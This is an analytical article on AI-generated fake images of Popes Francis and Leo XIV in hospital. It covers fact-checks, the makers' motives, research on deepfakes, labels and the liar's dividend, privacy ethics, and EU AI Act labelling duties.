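On 6 March 2025, the Vatican played a recording of Francis, still a patient in the Gemelli, thanking people for their prayers. A literal reading of the rule would forbid such a recording. The Vatican may read the rule more narrowly, or Francis may have made an exception for himself, since a pope can set aside a Church law of this kind.

Under either reading, the rule allows the photographs of Leo saying Mass in the hospital, because he was standing at an altar. The rule also does not cover AI-generated images, because a person who asks a model for a picture of a pope in bed has not photographed, filmed or recorded anybody. Paragraph 30 does not mention a penalty, whereas the same constitution threatens some people who break the secrecy of a papal election with excommunication.

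The rule can still affect how people react to a fake. It makes the Vatican unlikely to publish a genuine bedside photograph for comparison, but it also gives anyone who knows about it a reason to distrust every bedside photograph. The Journal quoted the rule as a reason for such distrust in February 2025, before discussing the flaws in a picture of Francis wearing a respirator mask.

### Genuine pictures of sick popes

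The rule may go back to a scandal over real photographs. In 1958 Pope Pius XII's doctor, Riccardo Galeazzi-Lisi, tried to sell pictures of his dying patient, according to Heschmeyer (2025) in *Don't Fall for Fake Pope Photos*, an article for the American organisation Catholic Answers. The doctor had to resign, and the Vatican barred him from its territory. Vian (2024), who edited the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano* from 2007 to 2018, writes that the doctor did sell the pictures to the French press, out of greed.

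Heschmeyer says only that this affair may have prompted the rule. That is a reasonable guess, since the rule forbids exactly what Galeazzi-Lisi did, but paragraph 30 gives no reasons, and John Paul II issued the rule 38 years after the affair.

The affair shows that there was a market for pictures of a dying pope long before anyone could generate them with AI. The supply was limited because only a few people could get into the room with a camera, and when one of them abused that position, the Vatican could identify him and throw him out. Someone with an image generator doesn't need to get into the room and has no position at the Vatican to lose.

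Illustrators could also depict a sick pope without access to him. Bridgeman Images, a picture library, holds a colour lithograph from a Sunday paper of 4 December 1955 that shows Christ appearing to Pius XII as he lay ill in bed. According to the caption, the pope had this vision one night in December 1954, the Vatican press office confirmed it, and he began to recover the next day, when there seemed to be no hope left. Readers could see that an artist had drawn the scene, but it otherwise closely resembles the AI videos of 2025 in which Jesus comes to Francis's hospital bed.

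John Paul II himself was photographed in hospital. Heschmeyer mentions pictures of him recovering in bed after Mehmet Ali Ağca shot him in 1981, and others of him sitting in a hospital room near the end of his life, in papal dress and red shoes. The bed pictures are older than the 1996 constitution. The later ones probably came after it, since he died in 2005, but they don't really show him on his sickbed, because he is sitting up and fully dressed.

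The Vatican has not always kept cameras away from sick popes. Heschmeyer thinks it draws the line at photographs of a pope in a hospital gown, attached to medical machines, or unconscious near death, and he writes that no such photographs exist of any pope. That last claim is probably too strong if Vian is right about what the French press bought in 1958, but the line he describes seems to match what the Vatican is willing to release. The picture of Francis in a respirator mask was well over that line, which made it more sensational and easier to doubt.

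### The fakes of Pope Francis in 2025

The closest precedent for the pictures of Leo dates from Francis's last stay in the same hospital. He entered the Gemelli on 14 February 2025, aged 88, with what turned out to be pneumonia in both lungs. On 21 February his doctors told a press conference that he was not out of danger, and the next day he had a respiratory crisis. Fake pictures of him in hospital were circulating by that weekend.

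EBU Spotlight, a fact-checking service of the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters, collected these examples:

| What it appeared to show | Where | Text posted with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuns and Jesus praying over Francis in bed (video) | TikTok and YouTube | "Let us pray for Pope Francis", in Portuguese |
| Francis in hospital (several images) | X, from an account based in Turkey | News, in Turkish, that he had mild kidney failure and was in critical condition |
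| Francis standing in front of James Hetfield, the singer of Metallica | X | A suggestion that the band's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* would suit the pope's death |
| Francis in bed in a respirator mask | X | A question about why the Vatican had not sent for two faith-healing pastors from Punjab |
| The mask picture, with nuns and a statue of the Virgin Mary (video) | YouTube | A request for prayers for his health |

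The investigators relied mostly on close visual inspection. In the TikTok video, the colours were too strong, people moved jerkily, and the man in the bed changed appearance from moment to moment and never looked much like Francis. At the end, an angel sprouted wings and embraced him. The account's profile was even stronger evidence, because the owner acknowledged using AI to make church-related material and offered lessons in how to do it.

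The still images were easier to check because several had the visible logo of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that can also generate pictures. The investigators also found no trace of a meeting with Hetfield in Vatican records or news archives, and the Vatican had released no pictures of Francis in his hospital bed.

Nobody knows how many people saw all this. EBU Spotlight gives no view or share counts, and Heschmeyer called the pictures viral on Catholic social media without giving figures. The Journal found the mask picture on Facebook, X, Threads and YouTube. By then, Facebook had labelled it false because other fact-checkers had already reviewed it. This is still much more evidence of spread than anyone has reported for the pictures of Leo.

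The captions are hard to reconcile with the theory of official silence. The owner of the Turkish account presented the pictures as illustrations of the Vatican's own announcement and did not claim to know anything the Vatican was hiding. A second Turkish post, listed among EBU Spotlight's sources, was about a blood transfusion and Francis being in more pain than the day before. These people had new medical news to post but no photographs to go with it, so they used generated images.

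The public had no pictures of Francis in hospital during his first or second week there, but the dated examples in the investigation are all from 22 to 24 February, when the news had become much worse. Alarming news seems to have set off the fakes, while the lack of pictures only made an opening for them. However, the investigators were writing on about 24 February and may have found mostly what was new that day. The TikTok video, which is undated in their report, could also be older.

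### What the Vatican released that spring

The Vatican issued a great deal of information about Francis, nearly all of it in words. Martínez Otón and Del Pino Díaz reconstructed the daily routine for his whole stay, from 14 February to 23 March. Each morning, accredited journalists received a short Telegram message about how the pope had slept. Later in the morning, the Vatican's spokesman, Matteo Bruni, briefed them off the record, and a medical bulletin followed, at first sometimes twice a day.

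The Vatican let about a hundred accredited correspondents report this medical news because it believed a journalist's judgment would make the information more credible. On its own social media accounts, it thanked people and asked for prayers but did not post the medical news.

According to the researchers, rumours grew around 5 March because nothing the public could see or hear confirmed the written reports that Francis was getting better, and some news organisations speculated about a "proof of life". The following evening, the Vatican played the recording of his voice, which sounded weak, during the nightly rosary for him.

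The Vatican released the first photograph ten days later, on Sunday 16 March, Francis's 31st day in hospital. It showed him sitting before the altar of the chapel in the hospital's tenth-floor papal apartment, where the Vatican said he had concelebrated Mass that morning. Noticias del 6 reported that the photographer stood behind him, so the picture showed him only partly from the side. Journalists had also just gone 72 hours without a medical bulletin, until a short statement on Saturday that his condition was stable and that he still needed oxygen.

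The picture was a cautious choice. It showed that Francis was well enough to sit in a chapel but spared him a close-up of his face, so people who wanted to know how ill he looked learned little from it.

### Did the strategy work?

Martínez Otón and Del Pino Díaz tested whether the Vatican's centralised messages controlled the story and kept false information from spreading. They mainly analysed 54 posts on X by Eva Fernández, the Vatican correspondent of the Spanish radio network COPE, whom they chose because she passed on official updates more methodically than her colleagues. Her posts relayed medical bulletins, Telegram messages, two press conferences, the recording and the photograph. The researchers coded each post for date, type, source, subject and tone.

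They also used Talkwalker, a program that tracks discussion on social media, to see who dominated the Spanish conversation about Francis on X and YouTube. The free version looks back only seven days, so they ran it once a week. These are the results for three weeks:

| Week | Mentions of #PapaFrancisco | Interactions | Potential reach | News outlets named among the leading accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
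| 1 | 36,500 | 319,700 | 362.9 million | RTVE, Euronews |
| 2 | 16,900 | 328,000 | 1.2 billion | Vatican News only |
| 3 | 105,600 | 914,400 | 38.8 billion | None |

The last reach figure is more than four times the number of people alive, so it can't be a count of individuals. Measures of this kind usually add up the followers of every account that posted, so they count the same person many times. The column on the right is more useful because it shows who led the coverage. By the third week, established news organisations had dropped out of the leading group, and most of the accounts that replaced them belonged to people with no editor.

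The researchers conclude that the strategy protected the Vatican's credibility and neutralised false information, at least on X. Their evidence doesn't establish the claim about false information. Posts by a correspondent who relays official updates show that the Vatican's communication was frequent and consistent, but not whether fewer people made or believed false stories as a result. Talkwalker measured volume and influence without sorting true posts from false ones, so its data can't show this either.

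In the same concluding pages, the researchers write that 80% of the information people shared was false despite the Vatican's efforts. They appear to take the figure from a remark by another Vatican correspondent, Juan Vicente Boo, who blamed American millionaires hostile to Francis. They don't explain how anyone arrived at it. If it were even roughly right, it would be hard to say that the false information had been neutralised.

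### Do official pictures stop fakes?

When Leo fell ill, the Vatican released a picture of him much sooner than it had for Francis.

| | Francis, 2025 | Leo, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In hospital | 14 February to 23 March | 13 to 17 October |
| Medical news | Daily at first, with gaps from 7 March | Daily |
| Fakes circulating | By the weekend of 22 and 23 February | By 16 October |
| First official photograph from inside | 16 March, day 31 | 16 October, day 4 |
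| What it showed | Francis at Mass, seen from behind | Leo at Mass, standing at the altar |

Leo's case shows that fakes can appear even when the wait for a photograph is only three days. A photograph on the first evening might still have reduced the demand for fakes, and another month-long wait might have led to more of them. One short illness and one long one are too few to tell, especially as image generators improved a great deal in the twenty months between them.

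A proper answer would need a count of new fakes on the same platforms before and after an official release, and nobody has published one for either pope. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because the Vatican released both photographs when the pope in question was getting better, and interest in sickbed scenes would probably have fallen then anyway. Leo went home the day after his photograph was released.

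The comparison also leaves out papal illnesses that led to no fakes. Fact-checkers have little reason to write about a pope's illness unless false pictures appear, so two cases drawn from their reports can't show how often illness leads to fakes, let alone what prevents them.

Official photographs still help people check suspicious images. El Imparcial's *Primeras imágenes del Papa León XIV tras su operación de pulmón* included a picture of Leo saying Mass at the Gemelli, so anyone could compare his face and condition with those in a suspicious image. But the same photograph also gives forgers up-to-date source material for a better fake. People can also confuse genuine images with fakes when both are circulating, as Crónica Central's mistaken verdict on the Vatican's pictures showed.

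### Why people make them

A fake is easier to believe when there is no real photograph, but someone still needs a reason to make it. The reasons vary a good deal in the documented cases, and the makers often seem to have more than one.

Devotion is the most obvious reason for the TikTok video of nuns and Jesus at Francis's bedside. Its caption was a call to prayer, and its maker, who was open about using AI, may never have expected anyone to take it as news. Heschmeyer assumed his readers knew that videos of Jesus and Mary visiting the pope were not real. But the account's owner also taught others how to make such material, and a video about a dying pope was a good way to attract an audience for that, so devotion may not have been the only motive.

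Other people wanted a laugh or a reaction, as with the Metallica picture and the parody post about JD Vance's supposed visit to Leo. Lead Stories had covered similar material after Francis died, including a fake video of Vance talking about his meeting with Francis. The question about the Punjabi pastors had a more serious purpose. Its author, who insisted on never mocking anyone's health, used the picture of Francis to mock faith healers who claimed to cure cancer and AIDS.

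Financial motives are easier to document for invented stories than for invented pictures. Lead Stories' *Franklin Graham and Pope Leo XIV Did NOT Have Live TV Discussion* (2026), published two weeks before Leo's operation, traced a story in which the pope humiliated the American evangelist on live television. A Facebook page called Carl Paoli posted a sensational summary on 27 September, with a link to a longer version published the same day on a website called Kaleido. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no report of such a broadcast from an established outlet.

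The fact-checkers call this "Viet Spam". The people behind it write a dramatic story once and reissue it almost unchanged with different celebrities, to draw visitors to websites often run from Vietnam. Lead Stories searched Facebook for the opening line of the Graham story and found other posts built on the same template. Facebook listed the Carl Paoli page as having 16 managers in Vietnam, one in Canada and one in Côte d'Ivoire.

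According to Lead Stories, the aim is traffic. Website owners usually make money from traffic by selling advertising, so the pope's opinion of Graham, or anyone's, hardly matters to them. They need a name that people will click on and a reason to click today. A pope in hospital provides both, and a generated picture costs almost nothing to add. A page can also use such pictures to collect followers and send them links later. The collapse pictures that Wannenmacher examined also came from Facebook pages, although he did not establish that the pages belonged to a business like this one.

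Somebody who has gathered thousands of people to pray for a sick pope could then easily defraud them by asking for donations in his name. But none of the captions that EBU Spotlight quoted included a request for money, and there is no report of one with the pictures of Leo.

The best-known political example, which didn't involve illness, was a 36-minute video in English that the YouTube channel Pan African Dreams posted in 2025. In it, Leo seemed to address Ibrahim Traoré, the president of Burkina Faso, telling him that he had read Traoré's words many times, more deeply each time. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that the video was made by morphing, in this case altering real footage of the pope to match an invented speech. Another channel, Nou se Legliz, posted a shorter version.

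Vatican News denied that the speech was real, pointing out that the same images repeated and that the pope turned the same two sheets of paper throughout. It added that the Vatican's website has the full text of all Leo's official speeches. Somebody made the video even though people could check it against those texts, which is a much better check than anyone has for a hospital room. El Cronista reported that the Vatican was concerned that people could use the pope's image for political influence in sensitive regions. The content fits that concern, since an admiring pope would be useful to any president. But a channel with a large audience can also earn money from YouTube, and the newspaper did not identify who was behind this one.

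No one has identified the makers of the October pictures either, and any of these motives is possible. Even if the posts that went with the pictures were found, they might not show why the pictures were made. On 24 February 2025, one person used the image of Francis in a respirator mask for a joke about faith healers, and another put it in a video asking for prayers. Whoever generated the image may have had neither purpose in mind.

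## What harm can such pictures do?

The October pictures could harm people by misleading them about Leo's health or making them doubt genuine pictures, and could also wrong Leo as a patient. Nobody has published a survey of people who saw the pictures, so the evidence on the first two harms comes from experiments with other material. Whether the pictures wronged Leo is mostly an ethical question.

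### False beliefs about the pope's health

Leo was in the Gemelli recovering from an operation, so anyone who thought the pictures were genuine would have been right about where he was and why. They would have been wrong to think that someone had got into the room with a camera, and probably wrong about details such as how ill he looked. None of the coverage describes his appearance in the pictures, so they may have made him seem better or worse than he was.

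The pictures of Leo collapsing in St Peter's Square, posted by two Facebook pages, could mislead people more seriously because they showed an event that never happened. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes research on whether fakes can make people remember invented events involving the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. In the first study, 6% of participants falsely remembered the event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service.

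The effect on political attitudes was much less consistent. The paid-service deepfake reduced participants' desire to vote for Harris by 23%, but an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. The deepfakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. A more realistic fake may therefore be easier to remember as a real event without being more persuasive.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a clearer difference between video and text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged the reputation of the person shown, while text-only fakes did not. Fact checks by journalists reduced the damage. That is encouraging for organisations like Newtral, but researchers can make sure that people in an experiment see the correction, while many people who see a fake online never see the fact check.

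These were videos and recordings about politicians. A still picture of a man in a hospital bed tells much less of a story, so the results may overstate what the pictures of Leo could do.

### Do labels help?

Facebook had put an "AI content" label on one of the collapse posts. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels of this kind on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The posts, 14 in the first experiment and 29 in the second, covered subjects including religious leaders, celebrities and politicians. Some people saw the post alone, and others saw it with one of several labels. After an unrelated task to distract them, they rated how strongly they believed the post's main claim.

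Labels had a real but modest effect, lowering belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 means that the average person who saw a label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 40th percentile of the group who saw none.

The wording of the label made some difference. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second experiment, the largest drop was 0.34, from a label saying that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people.

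Labels had less effect on what people said they would do with a post. On average, people were slightly less willing to share a labelled post, but labels that mentioned only AI made little difference. This makes sense for pictures of a sick pope, because someone who wants friends to pray for him can share a touching picture without caring how it was made.

Experiments with AI labels on text give a more mixed picture. The finding in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) comes from a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels sometimes made false posts about science more credible and reduced trust in accurate ones.

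Wittenberg and colleagues could not have detected that second effect, because every post they showed was misleading. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) included true posts as well. Its 1,354 participants, from the European Union and the United States, each saw 24 posts. Half the pictures were AI-generated and half were real, and each kind accompanied equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none, and adds a similar post about Leo for each combination of picture and claim.

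| Picture and claim | Effect of labels | A similar post about Leo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI picture, false claim | Fewer people believed the claim | The collapse pictures, presented as news |
| AI picture, true claim | Fewer people believed the claim | A generated hospital scene, with a caption that he was recovering from surgery |
| Real picture, false claim | More people believed the claim | An old photograph of him, with an invented diagnosis |
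| Real picture, true claim | No clear change | The Vatican's photographs of the Mass |

People seem to have taken the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true, though it described only the picture. They believed false claims with AI pictures 15.1% of the time when the picture had a label and 17.9% of the time when it did not. But when labels were used, they also rejected more true claims with AI pictures and were more likely to believe false claims with real photographs.

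To measure the overall result, the researchers used a score called sensitivity:

*d′* = *z(H)* − *z(FA)*

*H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, and *FA* is the share of false claims they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person with no general tendency to answer "true" or "false" would get about 59% of answers right at the first score and 58% at the second. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it means the labels failed to make people better at judging what was true.

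The participants also knew they had to identify false claims. People scrolling through their phones are probably less suspicious, so more than 18% of them might believe an unlabelled fake.

The second row of the table is closest to the October pictures. An AI label on them would have been correct, but some viewers might have taken it to mean that the news of Leo's recovery was also false. A fact-checker can avoid this by stating what is true as well as what is fake. Famiglia Cristiana did this by printing a genuine photograph with its warning.

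Labelling some AI pictures can also make people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each in April 2025. Six of the posts had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and in two of the three groups the researchers labelled three of those six. The labels reduced people's belief that the events shown were real by about 0.27 standard deviations for the labelled pictures, and raised it by about a fifth as much for the unlabelled ones.

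This side effect is small, but it matters when a platform misses many fakes. There is no report that any platform labelled the hospital pictures. If people were used to seeing labels on AI images, they may have trusted these pictures slightly more because the pictures had no label.

### Doubt about genuine pictures

Once people know that anyone can fake a convincing picture, they have a reason to distrust real ones. A person can then gain an advantage by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend.

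Doubt about whether a video is real can have serious consequences when a leader is ill. In Gabon, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off an unsuccessful military coup. The doubt benefited the president's opponents rather than the president.

Schiff and colleagues tested the more familiar version, in which politicians deny evidence against themselves. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real scandals involving four US politicians. Most participants read about a scandal, while 3,467 people in two of the studies watched it on video. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or a deepfake. One response stressed how hard it had become to know what was true. Another blamed political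 opponents, to rally the politician's supporters.

Both versions of the denial were effective against written reports of a scandal. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes a study in which 44% of people who had read about a scandal were against supporting the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the denial. Claiming the report was fake also won politicians more support than apologising or staying silent.

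The same lies failed against video, except in one study where blaming opponents had some effect. The lies also did not generally reduce trust in the media.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited through German-language social media and a survey site, a genuine clip of a US politician, either Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake, and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

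| Average rating | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Technical manipulation of the Phelan clip | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Technical manipulation of the Comey clip | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The two teams' results may differ because Schiff and colleagues compared a lie about a video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk has admitted it, which could lower people's opinion of the politician regardless of how well the lie works. The German data fit this explanation. The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points, but only 0.20 points of that, about a sixth, came through a stronger belief that someone had manipulated the clip.

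Even so, the claim did make people more suspicious of genuine video. Both teams had collected their data by early 2024, and AI video has improved a great deal since then, so it may now be easier to raise that suspicion. Neither team tested photographs, which people might doubt more readily than video because they have known for decades that photographs can be edited.

People can also doubt a real photograph when nobody has called it fake. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI version. Participants could not tell which they had seen. When asked afterwards whether the picture was AI-generated, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said it was, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI version without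 a label.

Adding the agency's credit to the real photograph reduced the share of participants who thought it was AI-generated, but only to 42.9%. The Vatican's photographs of Leo at Mass carried the same kind of credit. But the experiment used a single photograph, and participants had to answer yes or no, so many may have guessed. A picture of a pope at an altar, which several large news organisations published on the same day, should have been easier to trust.

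Adena and colleagues also offered participants a free newsletter from the website that had published the article. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. The researchers concluded that these beliefs drove people's behaviour. The evidence for that is weaker than for their main results, because they randomly assigned which picture people saw but not what people believed about it. Someone who already distrusted the website may have been more inclined to think it used AI.

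In Leo's case, there is no sign that such doubts became a public dispute. CBS News published the Vatican's photographs as genuine, as did the Jesuit magazine America in *First photos of Pope Leo since surgery released by the Vatican* (O'Connell, 2026). An English-language news search found no report of anyone challenging them. The closest thing to a challenge was Crónica Central's mistaken "false" verdict.

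The photographs were also hard to dismiss because hospital staff and Vatican police had attended the Mass, and Leo walked out in front of press photographers the next day. A longer illness with no public appearance would have given doubters more time, as in March 2025, when news organisations speculated about a "proof of life" for Francis.

Either side could have exploited the doubt. A person who claimed that Leo was dying could have called the picture of the Mass a deepfake. The Vatican could have dismissed a real, embarrassing leaked photograph as AI, and the lie would have been plausible because fact-checkers had exposed fake pictures of the same room that week. Nobody has reported that either happened.

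### Can an invented picture violate privacy?

Famiglia Cristiana was concerned with a different harm, the impression that someone had violated Leo's privacy. But nobody had entered the room. Privacy is often understood as control over true information about oneself, and whoever made the pictures had no such information. *Papa Leone esami con nome falso per difenderlo dagli hacker* (2026), a Zazoom article relaying a story from the newspaper Il Messaggero, reports that the hospital had Leo's tests done under a false name to protect the results from hackers. An image generator can't get round that precaution. Even if a generated picture showed the right drip or monitor, it would be a lucky guess, and viewers couldn't know that it was right.

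The fake pictures revealed no real medical secrets, but the impression of a breach can still do harm. Only a few people, including nurses, doctors and Leo's aides, could get into the room, so anyone who believed the pictures would have had to suspect one of them. The suspicion would not have seemed absurd, because a pope's doctor had betrayed his patient in this way in 1958. There is no report that anyone accused the staff in October.

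A fake can also pressure a patient into revealing real information. Suppose a picture shows a pope on a ventilator when he is actually sitting up in a chair. The most effective denial is a photograph of him in the chair or a detailed account of his breathing, so he has to choose between leaving the lie unanswered and giving up some of his privacy. The pictures of Leo are not known to have had this effect, and the Vatican's photographs showed him at Mass rather than in his room.

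The other reply to the objection is that someone can misuse a person's face without revealing anything about them. Most people would object if a stranger made a realistic picture of them lying ill in bed and posted it for thousands to see, probably even if every detail was invented. They would be bothered that another person had decided how they appear, in a situation where they would normally decide who may look at them.

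### Leo on faces and voices

Leo had made a similar argument nine months before his operation, in a message published on 24 January 2026 for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications. *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with the idea that a face and a voice belong to one person and reveal who that person is. Leo notes that the ancient Greeks used their word for "face", *prósōpon*, to mean a person. He also writes that "faces and voices are sacred" and that God created people in his image, so a human face carries a reflection of God's love.

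He therefore warned about AI systems that simulate people, writing that AI can deceive by making up parallel realities, "usurping our faces and voices". Later he listed deepfakes, along with digital fraud and cyberbullying, as harmful practices that "violate people's privacy and intimacy without their consent". Leo thus applied the word "privacy" to fabricated images, not only to the exposure of true secrets. Famiglia Cristiana made a similar complaint about the hospital pictures.

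A reader who doesn't share Leo's religious premise can still accept much of this, since the point about consent doesn't depend on it. The premise matters more for flattering fakes, which may be wrong for the same reason as cruel ones if a face is sacred. If fakes are wrong only because they hurt or deceive people, a kind and obviously imaginary picture may be acceptable.

Leo wrote that the task was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. He wanted platforms to look beyond profit, developers to be open about how they design and moderate their models, and lawmakers to curb false and manipulative content. In the passage on media companies, he asked that content made or altered by AI be "clearly marked and distinguished from content created by humans". He also called for education that teaches people to check sources and protect their own photographs and voice recordings from misuse.

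That last piece of advice is no use to Leo himself because, unlike an ordinary person, a pope can't choose to keep some photographs offline. He has to rely on other people's restraint, or on the platforms and lawmakers he was addressing.

Leo also wrote in the message that disinformation and mistrust grow when people fail to verify sources and fewer reporters gather facts where events take place. At the Gemelli, the public had only the Vatican's account to rely on.

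Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, released in May 2026, is much broader. Lotz (2026), in *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims after Trump calls fears a "hoax"*, recalls its warnings that AI could erode human judgment, deepen inequality and destabilise democracy. (The exchange in the headline was about the dangers of AI systems, not fabricated pictures.) Famiglia Cristiana saw the hospital pictures as a sign that the encyclical's concerns were becoming reality. The warning about human judgment fits the pictures best, since a viewer who can't tell a generated hospital room from a real one has lost some ability to judge what is true. The January message is more directly useful because Leo wrote in it about deepfakes and consent.

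### Three pictures compared

The two arguments lead to different answers for different pictures. The February 2025 video in which nuns and Jesus prayed over Francis in bed is a mild case, unless every unauthorised use of a face is a serious wrong. It revealed no medical fact, and the angel sprouting wings at the end made it obvious to most people that the scene was imaginary. Its maker did use Francis's likeness without any known permission and put him in a sickbed, but the video was meant to honour him, and artists have long made devotional pictures of sick popes.

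Without the angel, Jesus and the nuns, though, an equally reverent image could be a realistic picture of a pope asleep with a rosary in his hand. That would be more troubling, because viewers who believed it would think they were looking at a sleeping man who didn't know a camera was there. Making the picture flattering doesn't remove that problem, and it could also mislead people about his health by making a very sick man look peaceful.

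The picture of Francis in a respirator mask is the clearest wrong of the three. It showed a real, seriously ill man of 88 as helpless, and one person who posted it used it to mock faith healers. It, too, disclosed nothing about his treatment, because its maker did not need to know anything about it.

Even if the public has a legitimate interest in a pope's health, that interest can't justify a fake picture of him in hospital. It could be an argument for publishing a real photograph against his wishes, since people would learn something from it. If an invented picture discloses no fact, as its defenders say, it gives the public no information to weigh against the insult to the patient.

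Donald Trump's picture of himself as pope raises neither problem. In May 2025, a few days before the cardinals met to choose Francis's successor, Trump posted an AI-generated image of himself in an armchair, wearing a white cassock and a large gold cross. The White House then shared it, which added to the controversy, according to the Argentine broadcaster El Doce. Hardly anyone could have believed that the US president had become pope, and he plainly consented to the use of his face, since he published the picture himself.

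People could still find the Trump picture offensive, especially while Catholics were mourning Francis. Their complaint would be that Trump had mocked the papacy or the Church, not that he had harmed a patient or taken control of someone else's face. An argument based on a person's likeness can't settle that complaint. Excluding the picture would require a rule against disrespect, which would also exclude much ordinary satire.

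The Rimini memes of Leo, which irritated the Vatican according to Corriere Romagna, are harder to judge than other comic pictures because their makers used his face and not their own. The memes imitated paparazzi photographs, but they showed him with a cream pastry, neither ill nor humiliated. Any wrong was slight, and a clear AI label would probably have removed most of it. A label would help much less with the picture of Francis in the mask. Fewer people would believe it, but it would still show him helpless in front of strangers.

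## Which laws and platform rules apply?

Suppose that on 14 October 2026, the day after Leo's operation, a private individual in Italy asks an image generator for a realistic picture of the pope in a hospital bed and posts it on a social network without labelling it as AI-generated. Other people repost it.

The EU's AI Act, as it applied that week, probably did not require the user to label the picture, and it may not yet have required the company behind the generator to mark it. Italian criminal law could apply to the user and to some of the people who reposted the picture, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove harm and intent. Leo would have a better chance with a claim under the ordinary rules on personal data and the use of people's images.

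### What the generator's maker had to do

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in every EU member state. Article 50 sets separate duties for providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties.

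A provider has to mark the pictures its system makes in a way that software can read, and give people a way to check for the mark. It can use watermarks, Content Credentials or other methods, including another company's technology, as OpenAI does with Google's SynthID. The provider remains responsible for the marking, even if it is based outside the EU.

The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as this is technically feasible. If a mark disappeared after a long chain of screenshots, that alone wouldn't prove that the provider had broken the law. The duty covers both wholly generated pictures and real photographs that AI has substantially altered, so it doesn't matter whether the October fakes began as press photographs of Leo.

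Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU had amended the Act a few weeks earlier. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July (Tufarelli and La Porta, 2026). It gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August another four months to start marking their output.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 June | The Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling |
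| 20 July | The Commission publishes its final guidelines on Article 50 |
| 27 July | The Digital Omnibus takes effect |
| 2 August | Article 50 begins to apply, with extra time for marking by older generators |
| 13 to 17 October | Leo is in hospital |
| 23 October | Italy's decree on enforcing the AI Act takes effect |
| 2 December | The extra time for older generators ends |

The provider's duty therefore depends on when the generator came onto the market. The provider of a generator released in September had to mark the picture of Leo, but the provider of one released in the spring had until December to start marking images. The mark that Newtral found doesn't show which deadline applied, because OpenAI had been adding SynthID to its pictures since May, before the law required any marking. *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (Tremolada, 2026) confirms that the duty now covers older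 systems too.

A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. If the same company makes both the generator and its underlying general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the marking. This rule would probably cover ChatGPT.

Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says its main requirements are that providers add several layers of machine-readable marking and that deployers label deepfakes. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets its duties, and can expect more questions from the authorities. Regulators may reduce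 a fine for a company that has followed the code, but signing it isn't a defence in itself.

### Did the user have to label the picture?

Deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since 2 August, with no grace period. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software, no later than when they first see the picture. The provider's invisible watermark doesn't count, and neither does a notice buried in a menu.

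The picture of Leo would almost certainly be a deepfake under the AI Act, whose definition is close to the everyday one. It is meant to look like Leo, who is a real person. The hospital room doesn't have to match the real one, because the European Commission also counts things that could plausibly exist.

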